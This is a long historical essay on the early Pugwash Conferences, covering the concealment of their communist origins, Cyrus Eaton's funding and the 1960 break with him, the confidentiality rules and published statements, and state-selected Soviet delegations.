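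Russell lost other potential signatories because his list included communists. The American chemist Harold Urey told him that he did not mind communists from communist countries but disliked those from democratic ones. The Swedish physicist Manne Siegbahn complained that the East had misused peace conferences for propaganda. The German chemist Otto Hahn also refused, because he and the physicist Max Born were preparing an appeal by Western-minded Nobel laureates, which came out six days after Russell's. Infeld, who signed Russell's manifesto, had himself told Born that an appeal without known communists would be especially valuable. Infeld may have been right about Western opinion, but Russell wanted to show that scientists could agree across the political divide, which he could not do with an all-Western list.

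### Keeping the Federation out of sight

Russell wanted the conference to have two groups of organisers, one communist and one Western. He asked Muller to recruit the American scientists, but Muller said the job needed someone the American authorities liked better. In September 1955 Russell told Rotblat that he was not wholly convinced the conference was necessary and did not think it was his business to organise it.

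Burhop and Rotblat carried on anyway. Burhop did much of the work, sending progress reports to Biquard and Joliot-Curie and asking Oparin for the names of the Soviet participants. Roberts considers Burhop, Joliot-Curie and the Federation at least as important to the first conference as Rotblat was.

They took care to hide this from outsiders. In 1956 they planned to meet in India, which would cost about £8,000. The Federation offered £500, but Rotblat refused it, as he refused anything from a source he thought had political leanings. He believed that Rabinowitch and other Americans would stay away if anyone even mentioned the Federation. Burhop complained that they were losing chances to raise money, but he agreed that the invitations should name only individual sponsors. In December they postponed the meeting, mainly because they had not found the money, and the Federation's £500 would not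 have been enough. The crises over Suez and Hungary would also have made travel difficult.

Burhop went to Pugwash in July 1957 as a member of the technical staff, and his name was not on the conference's statement. He told Biquard that this was entirely his own decision, because the physicist Cecil Powell was already in the British group and with Burhop as well it would have looked "very left-wing". Bone writes that Russell made sure Burhop was not on the official list, and Rotblat recalls that Russell was afraid of the harm Burhop might do. Both accounts could be true if Burhop offered to stay off the list before Russell could ask him to.

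Burhop was unhappy that Rabinowitch's article on the conference named several organisations but left out the Federation. He accepted that publicity beforehand would have kept Americans away, but pointed out that the Federation's members in China, Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union would find the silence hard to understand. He was unsure how far he and Biquard were "justified in belittling the role of the Federation".

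Russell had been less careful himself at first. In June 1955, two weeks before he launched the manifesto, he sent the World Peace Council's assembly in Helsinki a speech criticizing the Council's demand for a ban on nuclear weapons. That October he agreed to speak at a London meeting of the British Peace Committee, the Council's affiliate. Lord Boyd Orr, a fellow sponsor, warned him about the people he was associating with. Russell replied that he would make his opposition to communism clear and that the communists would not use him any more than he would use them. He did state his opposition at the meeting, which probably limited the damage.

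He became stricter once the conferences had started. In November 1957 he turned down a nomination for one of the Council's peace prizes, saying he had to be seen to be impartial, and the next summer he withdrew his sponsorship of its congress in Stockholm. The Continuing Committee was similarly strict. It refused to send delegates to Moscow's disarmament congress and avoided the word "peace".

This separation mostly worked. Neither the Council nor the Federation paid for Pugwash, and there is no sign that either controlled it. But the people involved overlapped a good deal. Powell, who sat on the first Continuing Committee, also chaired the Federation's executive and later became its president. Skobeltsyn, another of the five original members, headed the committee that awarded the Soviet government's Lenin Peace Prize. The organisers lost very little money by keeping the Federation at a distance,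 but they had to be less than open about the conferences' origins. Critics could fairly have accused them of hiding what communists had done to start the conferences, but not of taking orders from Moscow. A US Senate subcommittee later used these origins to attack Pugwash.

### Cyrus Eaton's money and his friendship with Khrushchev

Eaton was born in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and made his fortune from coal, steel and railways in Cleveland, Ohio. A few days after the press conference in July 1955 he wrote to Russell, offering to finance a meeting of scientists "anonymously" at a house he owned in the village. Some of the organisers suspected a hoax, since Captain Pugwash was a cartoon pirate on British television. In September 1956 Russell asked him to help pay for the Indian meeting. Eaton declined, but left open the possibility of a meeting in Pugwash. The shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis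 had also offered money for a conference, in Monaco or on his yacht, but Rotblat recalls Russell saying that he wanted nothing to do with it. By the end of 1956 the organisers had decided to meet in Nova Scotia or not at all. Rotblat had turned down £500 because it came from the political left. A few months later he and Russell agreed to let Eaton alone pay for the whole conference.

According to Sachse's *Patronage Impossible* (2020), Eaton alone funded the first two conferences and paid for the fifth, in August 1959. Austrian public funds covered much of the cost of the third, in Austria in 1958, and Eaton gave $10,000 of the roughly $24,000 that donors contributed for American travel. He also provided staff. His assistant Betty Royon and her secretaries worked through the night to give participants a record of each day's talks the next morning, producing nearly 1,000 pages at the second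 conference alone. Her office also sent the proceedings to heads of government and a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists. The organisers did without most of this help at the fourth conference, at Baden near Vienna, and Rotblat thought the meeting suffered from poor organisation.

Eaton did not stay anonymous. In a television interview in May 1958 he said that surveillance in the United States had become more extensive than it was under Hitler, even counting the Gestapo. The House Un-American Activities Committee announced that it would summon him, but it never did. The same month Khrushchev, to whom Eaton had written about the second conference, sent him a friendly letter. Within days Eaton told the press about both the letter and the conference, though the Continuing Committee had decided to publish nothing. In September he visited Khrushchev in Moscow, went straight on to the Pugwash conference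 in Austria and gave one of the closing speeches in Vienna.

The problem got worse for the Americans in 1960. In May the Paris summit collapsed because the Soviets had shot down an American spy plane. Before leaving the city, Khrushchev waited at the airport for Eaton and his wife Anne to land, gave her a bouquet and chatted with the couple for twenty minutes in front of the cameras. On 1 July Eaton received the Lenin Peace Prize at a ceremony in Pugwash, and Skobeltsyn came from Moscow to make a speech. Newspaper readers could easily have concluded, mistakenly, that Eaton, the scientists and the Soviet government were part of one enterprise.

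The US government seems to have been fairly relaxed about Eaton. It let him travel, and it was building a secret nuclear shelter under a hotel owned by his railway company. American scientists worried more about his unpopularity with the public and in Congress than about any evidence that he was disloyal.

### The break of 1960

Rabinowitch had been complaining to Rotblat about Eaton's "drum beating" since November 1957. In May 1959 he explained that it mattered because Pugwash needed the trust of the "establishments" to carry messages between governments. He thought this job more important than rousing the world's scientists, for which Pugwash could ignore people who doubted its respectability. Eaton was also putting off other donors. The Ford Foundation turned down a funding request, partly because Pugwash looked too political and partly because Eaton already seemed to be paying for it.

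When Khrushchev proposed universal disarmament at the United Nations in September 1959, Eaton also urged the scientists to endorse it. Russell and Rotblat firmly opposed this. Rabinowitch told Eaton that scientists from both sides could meet only if they avoided statements that seemed to favour one side.

The Continuing Committee spent much of a three-day meeting in June 1960 on what to do about Eaton. Russell's wife Edith had complained that the published proceedings of one conference called him the founder of the movement. The Soviet members, Aleksandr Topchiev and Skobeltsyn, thought their colleagues were exaggerating the problem. Powell wanted to avoid a formal break, and several members feared the harm Eaton could do them through his friends in the press. They decided to ease him out, starting with Royon, the Cleveland secretary. Although the committee was trying to look less pro-Soviet,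 it replaced her as secretary for the coming Moscow conference with Vladimir Pavlichenko, the Soviet group's interpreter, whom Sachse identifies as a KGB man.

The American presidential campaign made the scientists even more nervous. Several withdrew from the Moscow conference, and Rotblat had to postpone it until after the election. Jerome Wiesner, who advised John F. Kennedy, told the committee in September that the Americans had worked for two years to win their government's support and might soon get it. The committee agreed that Eaton could come to Moscow as a guest and that nobody should speak to the press without consulting its members.

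A few days later a news agency reported Eaton as saying that "his" Pugwash scientists would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not let in Chinese physicists. The three American members, Rabinowitch, Harrison Brown and Bentley Glass, responded less gently than before in a letter to the newspapers, which the Federation of American Scientists reprinted in *Arms Control Debate Highlights UN General Assembly* (1960). They explained that scientists had started the conferences and ran them. They thanked Eaton for paying for three of the five and said he had never tried to influence the programme or the conclusions, a generous account given his telegrams about Khrushchev. They added that he could take part only as a guest from then on.

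The letter corrected Eaton's version of the origins, but its own version was also incomplete. It stated that Russell had launched an appeal in 1955 for scientists to meet, but did not mention Joliot-Curie, the French communist who had persuaded him to include the call for a meeting. The omission is unsurprising in a letter written during an American election campaign.

For the Americans the break was a success. Eaton went to Moscow that November and kept to the publicity rules, and Wiesner, soon to be Kennedy's science adviser, met his Soviet counterparts there. Sachse thinks Pugwash could become a channel to Washington only under the conditions the Americans had insisted on. She is probably right that they could not have brought many government advisers to a meeting the public thought was Eaton's. But Kennedy's victory must have helped at least as much, since it put people who already knew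 Pugwash into the White House.

The separation was less successful with the public. Rabinowitch and his colleagues wanted a new name, but the Soviet members resisted, and the press already knew the old one. In 1962 the organisation settled on Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs and let each national group shorten it, and the Americans left out "Pugwash". Eaton kept holding other meetings in the village, and newspapers still called him the founder.

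With the break, Pugwash also lost its most reliable source of money and office help. Americans thought Eaton was too close to Moscow, but the first major meeting after the public break took place in Moscow because the Soviet scientists had offered to host it.

### How seriously to take Eaton

Sachse agrees with Topchiev that there would have been no conferences without Eaton, but she also presents Eaton as a self-promoter whose provocations were too risky for the scientists. He can also be seen more favourably. He announced his plan for a "Thinkers' Lodge" in Pugwash in December 1954, seven months before the manifesto, because he wanted educated people to talk across political divides. In 1956 he brought together guests from China, the Soviet Union, Iraq, Israel and other countries to discuss the Middle East. To him the scientists' 1957 conference was one more in this series, which explains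 why he kept calling it his and makes the habit look less like simple vanity.

The scientists accepted Eaton's money and also adopted much of the format of his earlier meetings, where guests had talked behind closed doors, spoken only for themselves and spent their free time boating or playing croquet. People later called this format the Pugwash method. Eaton also wanted philosophers, historians and businessmen to join, but the scientists refused because they thought governments would listen to them as scientists.

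After the June 1960 meeting, the committee wanted a true history to correct the idea that Eaton had founded the conferences. Rotblat's official account, published in 1962, traced their origins from the atomic scientists' campaigns of the 1940s to Russell's manifesto. Rotblat treated Eaton as one of several possible funders and implied, correctly, that Eaton had broken his promise to stay anonymous. But he did not mention what Eaton's own conferences had contributed, so a historian who knew only this book would not learn where the format came from or that Eaton had ideas of his own.

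Eaton's ideas were sincere, but his judgement was questionable. He told American television viewers that the Russians would lose interest in military exploits as they got better homes and more cars. When he toured Eastern Europe in 1960, even his communist hosts found him badly informed about Germany, then the most dangerous dispute in Europe, and preferred talking to his wife. The scientists had good reason to stop him from speaking for them, but they could have done so without leaving his conferences and the Federation out of their history. The usual count of twenty-two participants at the first Pugwash conference still omits Eric Burhop, who helped organise it and attended.

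## Confidential sessions and public statements, from 1957

Scientists at a Pugwash conference talked in confidence for several days and then usually published a statement. The organisers wanted participants to speak more freely than they could at home, and they wanted the public to see that scientists from rival blocs could agree on something. It was hard to do both, because participants often did not want the most useful parts of a discussion reported in the newspapers.

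### A conference at Sopot

By September 1966, when the sixteenth conference met in Sopot, Poland, the organisers had a settled routine. The Continuing Committee still controlled the programme and invitations. From 1962 it had two members each from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and one each from Western Europe, Eastern Europe and Asia. National groups proposed most of the guests, and the Committee shared out the places. For a conference in India in early 1964, Pugwash (1963) announced in its newsletter that it would invite nine people each from the United States and the Soviet Union, six from India, five from Britain and three each from China and France.

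Pugwash (1966) listed about eighty participants and observers at Sopot, including Paul Doty, Franklin Long, Henry Kissinger and Mikhail Millionshchikov. These four met again in Moscow fifteen months later. The group stayed in a large hotel with its own beach, and the weather was good enough for swimming in the Baltic. The holiday atmosphere was deliberate. Kraft and Sachse describe how the Committee set aside small private rooms for unplanned conversations and filled the spare hours with banquets, concerts and picnics.

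Participants wrote papers, which the organisers circulated beforehand, and discussed them in plenary sessions. Working groups, which became routine in 1961, did the more detailed work. The Sopot conference had four, which covered disarmament in Europe, political settlements in Europe, general and complete disarmament, and smaller steps such as a wider test ban. Each group had members from East and West and wrote a report. The Continuing Committee then drew up a public statement from the reports.

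A non-attribution rule, often called the Chatham House Rule, applied throughout. Participants could use what they had heard but could not reveal who had said it. *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009) uses the phrase "private, but not secret". The Committee wanted people to take ideas home and pass them quietly to officials they knew, which complete secrecy would have prevented. It had no formal penalty for breaking the rule, but it could leave a person off the next guest list. Pugwash had no members to expel, and it did not register as an international organisation until 1991.

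### The case for closed doors

Leo Szilard made a good argument for privacy in a memorandum written less than two weeks after the first conference (Szilard, 1957). He wrote that when a statesman says something, people first ask why he is saying it, but when a scientist says something in a discussion aimed at finding the truth, they need only ask whether it is true. He complained that the conference had spent much of its time on a public statement and might otherwise have been more useful.

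He proposed a new series of meetings, each with about twenty scientists and some observers whose opinions mattered to governments. The organisers would settle the communiqué before anyone arrived. It could list topics and points of view but must not claim a consensus. He thought Khrushchev and Nixon might come to the fifth meeting if the series went very well.

Szilard was too optimistic about scientists. Kraft and Sachse found that participants postured along national lines throughout these years, particularly during crises, and Szilard himself expected that some observers would not feel free to say what they thought. Closed sessions made it less risky for a Soviet academician or an American adviser to depart from his government's position, but some risk remained because he had to return home.

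In October 1963, after the conference at Dubrovnik in Yugoslavia, a *New Scientist* columnist writing as Geminus complained that he could find hardly an original idea in the public statement. He thought Pugwash had become more valuable as an unofficial channel between East and West than as a source of new proposals. Joseph Rotblat replied that public statements were "hardly a fair measure" of the conferences. New ideas, he wrote, came up in the working groups, at meals or during a swim in the sea.

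Rotblat gave an example that the Committee had left out of its statement. Someone at Dubrovnik had suggested that a country could demand extra inspections under a test ban if it put down a large deposit, say $100 million, which it would lose if its suspicion proved unjustified. Rotblat did not name the person, so he kept to the non-attribution rule while giving Geminus a specific proposal to consider.

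I would not call the example decisive, though.

 

Rotblat was asking outsiders to believe that Pugwash did its best work in private. He was probably right, but a front organisation could have said the same, and a reader of the *New Scientist* had no way of telling whether Pugwash was one.

### Who was bound by a statement

Everyone attended Pugwash as an individual, so its statements never committed a government, but the early ones did commit the people who adopted them, at least morally. This suited Bertrand Russell, who expected a text agreed by political opponents to carry weight (Nickerson 2013, *Taking a Stand*).

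Twenty people signed the first conference's statement. Pugwash (1957) published it with their admission that scientists' political opinions are as diverse as anyone else's, which made it difficult to agree on a text about controversial matters. They also wrote that they had tried not to inflame differences, for example by not stressing technical points that either bloc would find unwelcome. This was honest, but it would have worried anyone relying on them for the technical points. Szilard refused to sign. He thought the statement called for an end to bomb tests in "a somewhat misleading, even though very meek, fashion".

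The most ambitious text of this kind was the Vienna Declaration, which the third conference adopted in Austria in September 1958. Eugene Rabinowitch and Rotblat worked on it through several drafts. Its seven sections cover the need to end all wars, the requirements for ending the arms race, what a nuclear war would mean, the hazards of bomb tests, international cooperation in science, technology in the service of peace, and the responsibilities of scientists.

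Parts of the declaration are vague, but others are specific. Like Russell, the participants doubted that a ban on nuclear weapons would survive the start of a war, and they estimated that a major industrial power could begin accumulating them again in less than a year. They admitted that completely reliable inspection of far-reaching nuclear disarmament might be impossible. Neither point helped the Soviet campaign for a ban. They also wrote that fallout from tests would claim a significant number of victims, which was unwelcome to all three governments then testing bombs.

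Eugene Wigner is listed with the other participants at the head of the declaration, which includes a warning that "unfounded faith in defensive measures" might contribute to the outbreak of war. He later supported missile defence. He may have changed his mind or considered his own faith well founded, but in either case putting his name to a long, general text had committed him to little.

The Continuing Committee also looked for support from people who had not attended. In March 1959 Russell sent the declaration to many thousands of scientists and asked in a questionnaire whether they approved of it and which activities they thought most urgent (Russell 1959). The choices included large open meetings to influence world opinion and smaller, possibly private, conferences. The leaders were evidently still willing to consider a more public organisation.

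That summer's conference on biological and chemical weapons again produced a statement under individual names. *Nature* published it as "Pugwash International Conference of Scientists" (Thibault, Lwoff and colleagues, 1959), with twenty-six authors, including Pavlichenko, the interpreter with KGB ties.

A vote by the whole conference could also be misleading about how a text was produced. Participants in London unanimously approved a statement in September 1962, but Rabinowitch had written a first draft by 16 January, according to McMaster University's *BRACERS Record Detail for 46316* (2014). Linus Pauling voted for the statement with a reservation that the unanimous result did not show. He told a Norwegian correspondent that he agreed with it "essentially" but felt that the Germans themselves should decide about reunification.

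At Dubrovnik a year later, the Continuing Committee issued the statement in its own name. The committee met for three days before the conference and again on the last two days. The other participants no longer had to endorse a common text, which probably made it easier for government advisers to attend. They might have had to explain a signature at home, and refusing to sign would have drawn attention to the disagreement.

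Under the new arrangement, the only Russians responsible for the Dubrovnik statement were those on the Committee. This was easy to miss. Geminus, for example, thought it significant that influential Russians had "actually put their names to these proposals".

Pugwash's leaders still issue statements in their own name. Pugwash attributes the Dagomys Declaration of 1988 to its Council, and the Pugwash Council's *Hiroshima Declaration* (2025) rejects nuclear deterrence and asks states to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. British Pugwash (2025) still describes meetings as mainly off the record, with participants speaking only for themselves. Someone who believes in deterrence can therefore attend without endorsing the Council's view, but may have trouble convincing journalists of that.

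### What the Committee left out at Sopot

The newsletter printed the Sopot working groups' reports after the public statement, so readers can see what the Continuing Committee changed. Because the reports are summaries and name no speakers, the actual arguments were probably sharper.

Vietnam was the hardest subject. The participants discussed it at a special plenary session one evening and "did not mince words", according to the newsletter, which Rotblat edited. In the working group on general disarmament, some people condemned what they called American aggression, while others condemned the attack on South Vietnam by forces from the North. Some felt that Vietnam was a proving ground for new chemical weapons. The list of participants included nobody from Vietnam or China.

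Even so, the group agreed that the war should end in a negotiated settlement based on the Geneva Agreements, with foreign troops leaving South Vietnam and the Vietnamese free to settle their own affairs. It also asked the Committee to consider setting up a study group of eminent scientists from neutral countries.

The Committee mentioned none of this in public. It announced that the conference had been unable to reach "any agreed conclusions" on the causes of the war or on ways to end it. This was defensible, because a working group did not speak for everyone at Sopot. But the Committee was evidently willing to publish one group's opinion on some other subjects, since it reported the same group's unanimous view that communist China should join the United Nations, which the American government opposed.

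Pugwash had some reason to be cautious about Vietnam. A communist newspaper could have quoted the call for foreign troops to leave as a verdict against the United States, although some who agreed to it blamed North Vietnam. Rotblat admitted in the newsletter that the discussion had been more useful than anyone could tell from the public statement.

The Committee's changes on Europe are harder to defend. The working group on European disarmament discussed a zone without nuclear weapons "in very great detail" and could not agree. The Committee left this out of its section on Europe, but in a later section it reported another group's favourable remarks about the Polish government's plans for such a zone. Politeness may partly explain this, since the Polish Academy of Sciences was sponsoring the conference. Still, anyone who read only the statement would have thought the Polish plans had more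 support than they did.

On inspection, the European group agreed that governments could check a first withdrawal of troops without special machinery, but added that further withdrawals would need special control measures. The Committee similarly kept only the first point.

It also removed the nationalities of the people who held one opinion, which made the opinion worth reporting. Group members from both East and West Germany had argued that a non-aggression pact could get round the Western refusal to recognise East Germany. In the statement, this became "The view was expressed". The non-attribution rule did not require the change, because the report had not named any individuals either.

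In the statement, the Committee did say plainly that the participants had failed to agree on freezing missile defences or offensive missiles, the subject that Wiesner and Doty would take to Moscow the next year. The public could also read the working groups' reports in the newsletter, which cost Americans 25 cents an issue in 1963. But journalists tended to work from the press statement, as the *New Scientist* did after Dubrovnik.

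According to *Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*, the leaders of Pugwash generally preferred low-key statements on narrow technical or political issues and thought sweeping calls for peace would be counterproductive. Such cautious statements gave opponents little to quote, but they also did little to answer people, including members of the US Senate, who wanted to know what was going on behind the closed doors.

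### Russell, Pauling and Szilard

Three of the most famous people in Pugwash did not fit easily into this system. One was Szilard, who disliked waiting for a committee. After the first conference he explored holding his own series of meetings through the University of Chicago. By September 1960 he was corresponding directly with Khrushchev and with Aleksandr Topchiev, who sat on the Continuing Committee, and letters from Szilard (1960) show that he gave copies to William Foster in Washington. The other members could reasonably have worried that Soviet officials would confuse his proposals with theirs. But they did not shut him out, and he attended the Dubrovnik conference in 1963, the year before he died.

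Szilard differed with the Committee mostly about method. He wanted private talks with people close to government, and Pugwash moved partly towards this approach, while Russell increasingly put his energy into mass protest. In September 1961, aged 89, Russell went to prison over an anti-nuclear demonstration. Early in 1962 he wrote that he had sent the British prime minister an ultimatum and was preparing to occupy Parliament Square. In September 1962, Pugwash was expecting Lord Hailsham, a member of the prime minister's government, to open its London conference.

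Some colleagues understandably found this awkward, but Rotblat's letters to Russell are warm. Russell paid for a secretary to help Rotblat, and in one letter, summarised in McMaster University's *BRACERS notes*, Rotblat wrote that Russell's encouragement had come when he was "very much downcast" about Pugwash. Rotblat also still found Russell's name useful. In July 1962, according to McMaster's *BRACERS Record Detail for 117623*, he asked Russell to sign letters requesting messages to the conference from U Thant, the head of the United Nations, and from the leaders of Canada and Yugoslavia.

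Russell could be strict with other people. In the spring of 1962, Rotblat was quarrelling with Wayland Young, the Pugwash publicity officer, over Rotblat's history of the conferences and the purpose of Pugwash. Russell advised Rotblat to suspend Young solely for refusing to obey the Committee's instructions. Pauling also sided with Rotblat, partly because Young was not a scientist.

Pauling quarrelled with the American organisers over how they chose participants. Five Americans, including Kissinger, had declined to join a conference resolution, probably at Stowe, Vermont, in September 1961. Pauling wrote to the American planning committee that such a large group of dissenters from one country endangered the conferences. He added that the five were not distinguished scientists and seemed to be specialists in military problems, and he wanted a different selection method.

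The leaders had good reason to want military specialists, who understood the weapons under discussion and whom officials might listen to afterwards. Pauling was a more difficult guest for anyone trying to win Washington's confidence. The Press' *PRO-SOVIET BIAS* (1961) reported that a Senate subcommittee had accused him of such bias. Even if the charge was unfair, it could make other Americans nervous.

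In May 1962 Pauling told Russell that he would not come to London, but Russell wanted the signatories there to reaffirm the 1955 manifesto and persuaded him to come. Oregon State University's *Activity Listings* (1962) includes a letter to his wife in which Pauling called the conference "Disappointing" and wrote, "I may give Pugwash up." He had confronted Bentley Glass, of the Continuing Committee, about accusations Glass had made against him, which Pauling thought were made without evidence. Pauling was not on the participant lists for Dubrovnik or Sopot, though the newsletter warmly congratulated him in October 1963 when he won the Nobel Peace Prize.

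This looks more like discipline than suppression. All three men could still speak in public, and they did so constantly. Pauling objected to Kissinger and the others partly because they had refused to join the majority, so he was hardly defending dissent. Both he and the leaders wanted to control the guest list, but he wanted eminent scientists who would speak out together, while the leaders wanted people who could talk to governments.

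The leaders' choice suited a broker better. But an invitation-only network could drop a scientist without giving a reason, and the scientist had nobody to appeal to. The Committee also wrote the public statements, so a participant who disagreed with it could not be sure that outsiders would find out.

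## Delegations chosen by the state: the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and China

Communist governments decided which of their scientists attended Pugwash conferences, even though the Continuing Committee chose whom to invite. For the first conference, in 1957, Bertrand Russell invited the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa and the biologist Nikolai Nuzhdin. The Soviet authorities kept both men at home and instead sent Aleksandr Topchiev, Dmitri Skobeltsyn and the biophysicist Aleksandr Kuzin, with Vladimir Pavlichenko as interpreter. Kapitsa first took part in 1960, at the conference in Moscow.

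In a state-selected delegation, the government or ruling party chooses the participants, briefs them beforehand and debriefs them afterwards. Western critics correctly believed that the Soviet scientists at Pugwash were such a delegation. The value of talking to such delegates depended on what they could do when they got home.

### Orders from the party

Fabian Lüscher, a historian who has worked in the records of the Soviet Pugwash group, describes in Kraft and Sachse's volume how the group's delegates were approved and instructed. The Soviet Academy of Sciences ran the group, and the Presidium of the Communist Party's Central Committee, then the country's top leadership, approved the delegates. Before a conference, the Academy gave them written directives, which Lüscher treats as coming from the party.

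The directives for the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Canada in spring 1958, were twelve pages long. The delegates' main task was to "mobilize scientists" against nuclear weapons and tests. They were to open with a statement about Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union had launched the previous October, and to say that mankind now had to choose between peaceful coexistence and nuclear war. The Americans already knew that a rocket able to launch a satellite might also carry a bomb. For the third conference, in Austria that September, the delegates were ordered to get the other participants to condemn American and British military operations in the Middle East. At the fourth, they were to reject Western objections that nobody could police a test ban properly.

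Diplomats often carry instructions like these, and the people who deal with them learn to take that into account. One instruction for Lac Beauport was worse because it concerned a scientific question. The delegates were to say that fallout from bomb tests could cause cancer and genetic damage but peaceful nuclear installations posed no danger. Soviet research on low doses of radiation was only just beginning, yet the party was telling its experts what to conclude on a subject where other participants might have relied on their expertise.

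After a conference, the head of the delegation reported to the Academy. Topchiev's report on the 1957 meeting mentioned fierce political disagreements, mostly between Americans and Soviets, but concluded that scientists from different systems could find "a common language". Lüscher points out that Topchiev needed to say both things to assure his superiors that the delegation had conceded nothing and to convince them that another meeting would be worthwhile.

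The official statement on the Moscow conference of 1960 called the discussions "cordial and constructive", but the Soviet delegates told their superiors that the Americans had argued and made accusations from the start. They said Paul Doty had repeatedly provoked disputes. The Soviet delegates had good reason to exaggerate the quarrels and the organisers to play them down, so the truth probably lies between the two accounts.

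The party also used Pugwash for propaganda at home. In the summer of 1957 Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, told the Central Committee that it should take advantage of the growing movement of scientists against nuclear tests. On 2 August the Committee ordered extensive press coverage of the Pugwash conference and a large meeting of scientists in Moscow. By mid-August 198 Soviet scientists had signed a statement supporting the latest Soviet proposal to halt testing without inspections. Topchiev and Skobeltsyn published nearly identical articles on the same day in two national newspapers, and on 6 September more than two thousand scientists and scholars gathered in Moscow.

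Critics were plainly right that the Soviet government exploited Pugwash. Kraft and Sachse write that the Western leaders of Pugwash knew they had to watch for manipulation by Moscow. But these leaders could do nothing about what *Pravda* printed, and could only try to avoid saying the same thing in their own statements.

### Topchiev's access to Khrushchev

Topchiev was an organic chemist who had joined the party in 1932 and served as a deputy minister for higher education. As vice-president and chief scientific secretary of the Academy, he was senior enough to have contributed to the directives it addressed to him. He reported on his foreign trips to the Central Committee and sometimes directly to Khrushchev.

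Topchiev was also very careful. On 25 October 1956, two days after the Hungarian uprising began, he met Russell and Cecil Powell in a Welsh village to discuss the planned conference. When Russell asked about Hungary, Topchiev answered that he could hardly give a correct account, because he had no Soviet newspapers and the English ones contradicted each other. This account comes from his own notes, so he may have said more than he thought it wise to write down. But if he had openly criticised the Soviet government, he would probably not have led the delegation to Canada the next summer.

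At Lac Beauport, Leo Szilard suggested that ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists meet unofficially to discuss disarmament. Topchiev liked the idea and wrote to Khrushchev about it in June 1958, with the support of Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic programme, and Efim Slavskii, the minister in charge of it. They attached a memorandum that asked for a general easing of Cold War tensions, including troop cuts, more trade and more scientific exchange. On 17 June, about ten weeks after the conference, the party leadership told them to prepare for a visit.

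The meeting did not take place that year. Szilard tried again in 1960, and American and Soviet scientists met for private talks in Moscow that December, right after the Pugwash conference. These talks grew into the Soviet-American study group to which Doty and Jerome Wiesner belonged. The Soviet leadership had approved Szilard's idea quickly, but it took more than two and a half years to bring the scientists together.

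In 1959 Szilard sent Topchiev a paper for Khrushchev which accepted that both sides would keep nuclear weapons and deter each other with them. Soviet policy was complete disarmament. Topchiev brought the paper to the leaders' attention by forwarding it to the Central Committee, but he described part of it as "a cynical price list of cities" for mutual destruction. He advised against publishing it in the Soviet Union because the editors would have to attack it, which would damage relations with a useful man. He may have meant the insult, or he may have thought it the safest way to put a forbidden idea in front of the leadership.

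Other Soviet participants were well connected too. Skobeltsyn sat on the scientific committee that advised the United Nations on atomic energy. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist, took over the Soviet group in 1964. Frank von Hippel later credited him and Lev Artsimovich, among others, with changing their government's position on missile defence. Liudmila Gvishiani, a political scientist who attended several Pugwash meetings in the late 1960s and early 1970s, was the daughter of the prime minister, Aleksei Kosygin.

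### Vladimir Pavlichenko and the KGB

Lüscher, like Sachse, states as fact that Pavlichenko worked for the KGB, the Soviet security service, and writes that Pavlichenko monitored the 1957 conference for it. This is very likely true, since the Soviet state routinely watched citizens who travelled abroad, but the published evidence is weaker than the confident wording suggests. Lüscher used the Academy's records extensively, but on this point he cites two earlier histories and no KGB document.

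If Pavlichenko was a KGB man, interpreting put him in an excellent position to gather intelligence, because he heard what both sides said, including remarks they would not repeat in a plenary session. The non-attribution rule would not have stopped him from reporting those remarks, and an American who spoke frankly through him was probably informing the KGB. The Soviet scientists would have had even more reason to be careful, because he could report on them. This may be why Topchiev thanked Rotblat only in private for opposing the Moscow disarmament congress.

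The Soviet authorities sent Pavlichenko, apparently to spy on their own scientists, because they did not entirely trust them to behave. This does not make Pugwash a KGB operation. Pavlichenko also co-wrote several Soviet books about Pugwash, so a Soviet reader who wanted to know what the scientists had discussed would have learned it partly from him.

### Millionshchikov's report of 1972

The Soviet leaders of Pugwash also had to defend it at home. In September 1972 Millionshchikov drafted a memorandum to the Academy on the results of the movement's first fifteen years. Matthew Evangelista, an American political scientist, found it in the Academy's archive after the Soviet Union collapsed and used it to learn how Soviet participants judged the effect of Pugwash on Soviet–American negotiations. But Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, a set of reviews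 of research on Pugwash, describe the memorandum as an attempt to justify continued government support.

This purpose makes the memorandum weak evidence that Pugwash influenced Soviet policy. Millionshchikov wrote it a few months after the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, when claiming to have helped would have been especially useful to him. An American scientist asking the Ford Foundation for money would have been tempted to make a similar claim.

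The memorandum is better evidence about the position of the Soviet group. If Pugwash had been a reliable instrument of the party, the group's head would hardly have needed to explain in 1972 why the state should keep supporting it. He had to persuade officials in Moscow that the conferences were good for the Soviet Union. His American colleagues also had to defend the conferences to their government, by persuading officials in Washington that the Soviet Union was not the only country to benefit.

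### The paradox of state strength

*The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) compares the Soviet Union before and after 1989. In the 1980s, an international community of scientists and other supporters of disarmament had considerable success influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. When the political system opened up after 1989, they could promote their ideas more freely but had more trouble getting anyone to carry them out.

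In a highly centralised state a few people make the decisions, and a scientist who convinces them does not have to deal with a parliament or hostile newspapers afterwards. Evangelista gives an early example in his commentary in Kraft and Sachse's volume. The Soviet Foreign Ministry at first much preferred openly pro-communist organisations to Pugwash. Khrushchev overruled it because Szilard, who had met and corresponded with him, had convinced him that Pugwash and private Soviet–American talks were worthwhile.

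Evangelista's comparison of two periods in one country does not establish that controlled Soviet scientists could reach their leaders more easily than free American scientists could reach theirs. The claim looks doubtful for the Kennedy years, when Wiesner worked in the White House. American officials also put limits on their own scientists. Evangelista and colleagues note that in the early 1960s the State Department forbade advisers to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. The two countries differed more clearly in what happened after a leader agreed. Khrushchev could approve a policy more or less alone, but Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty.

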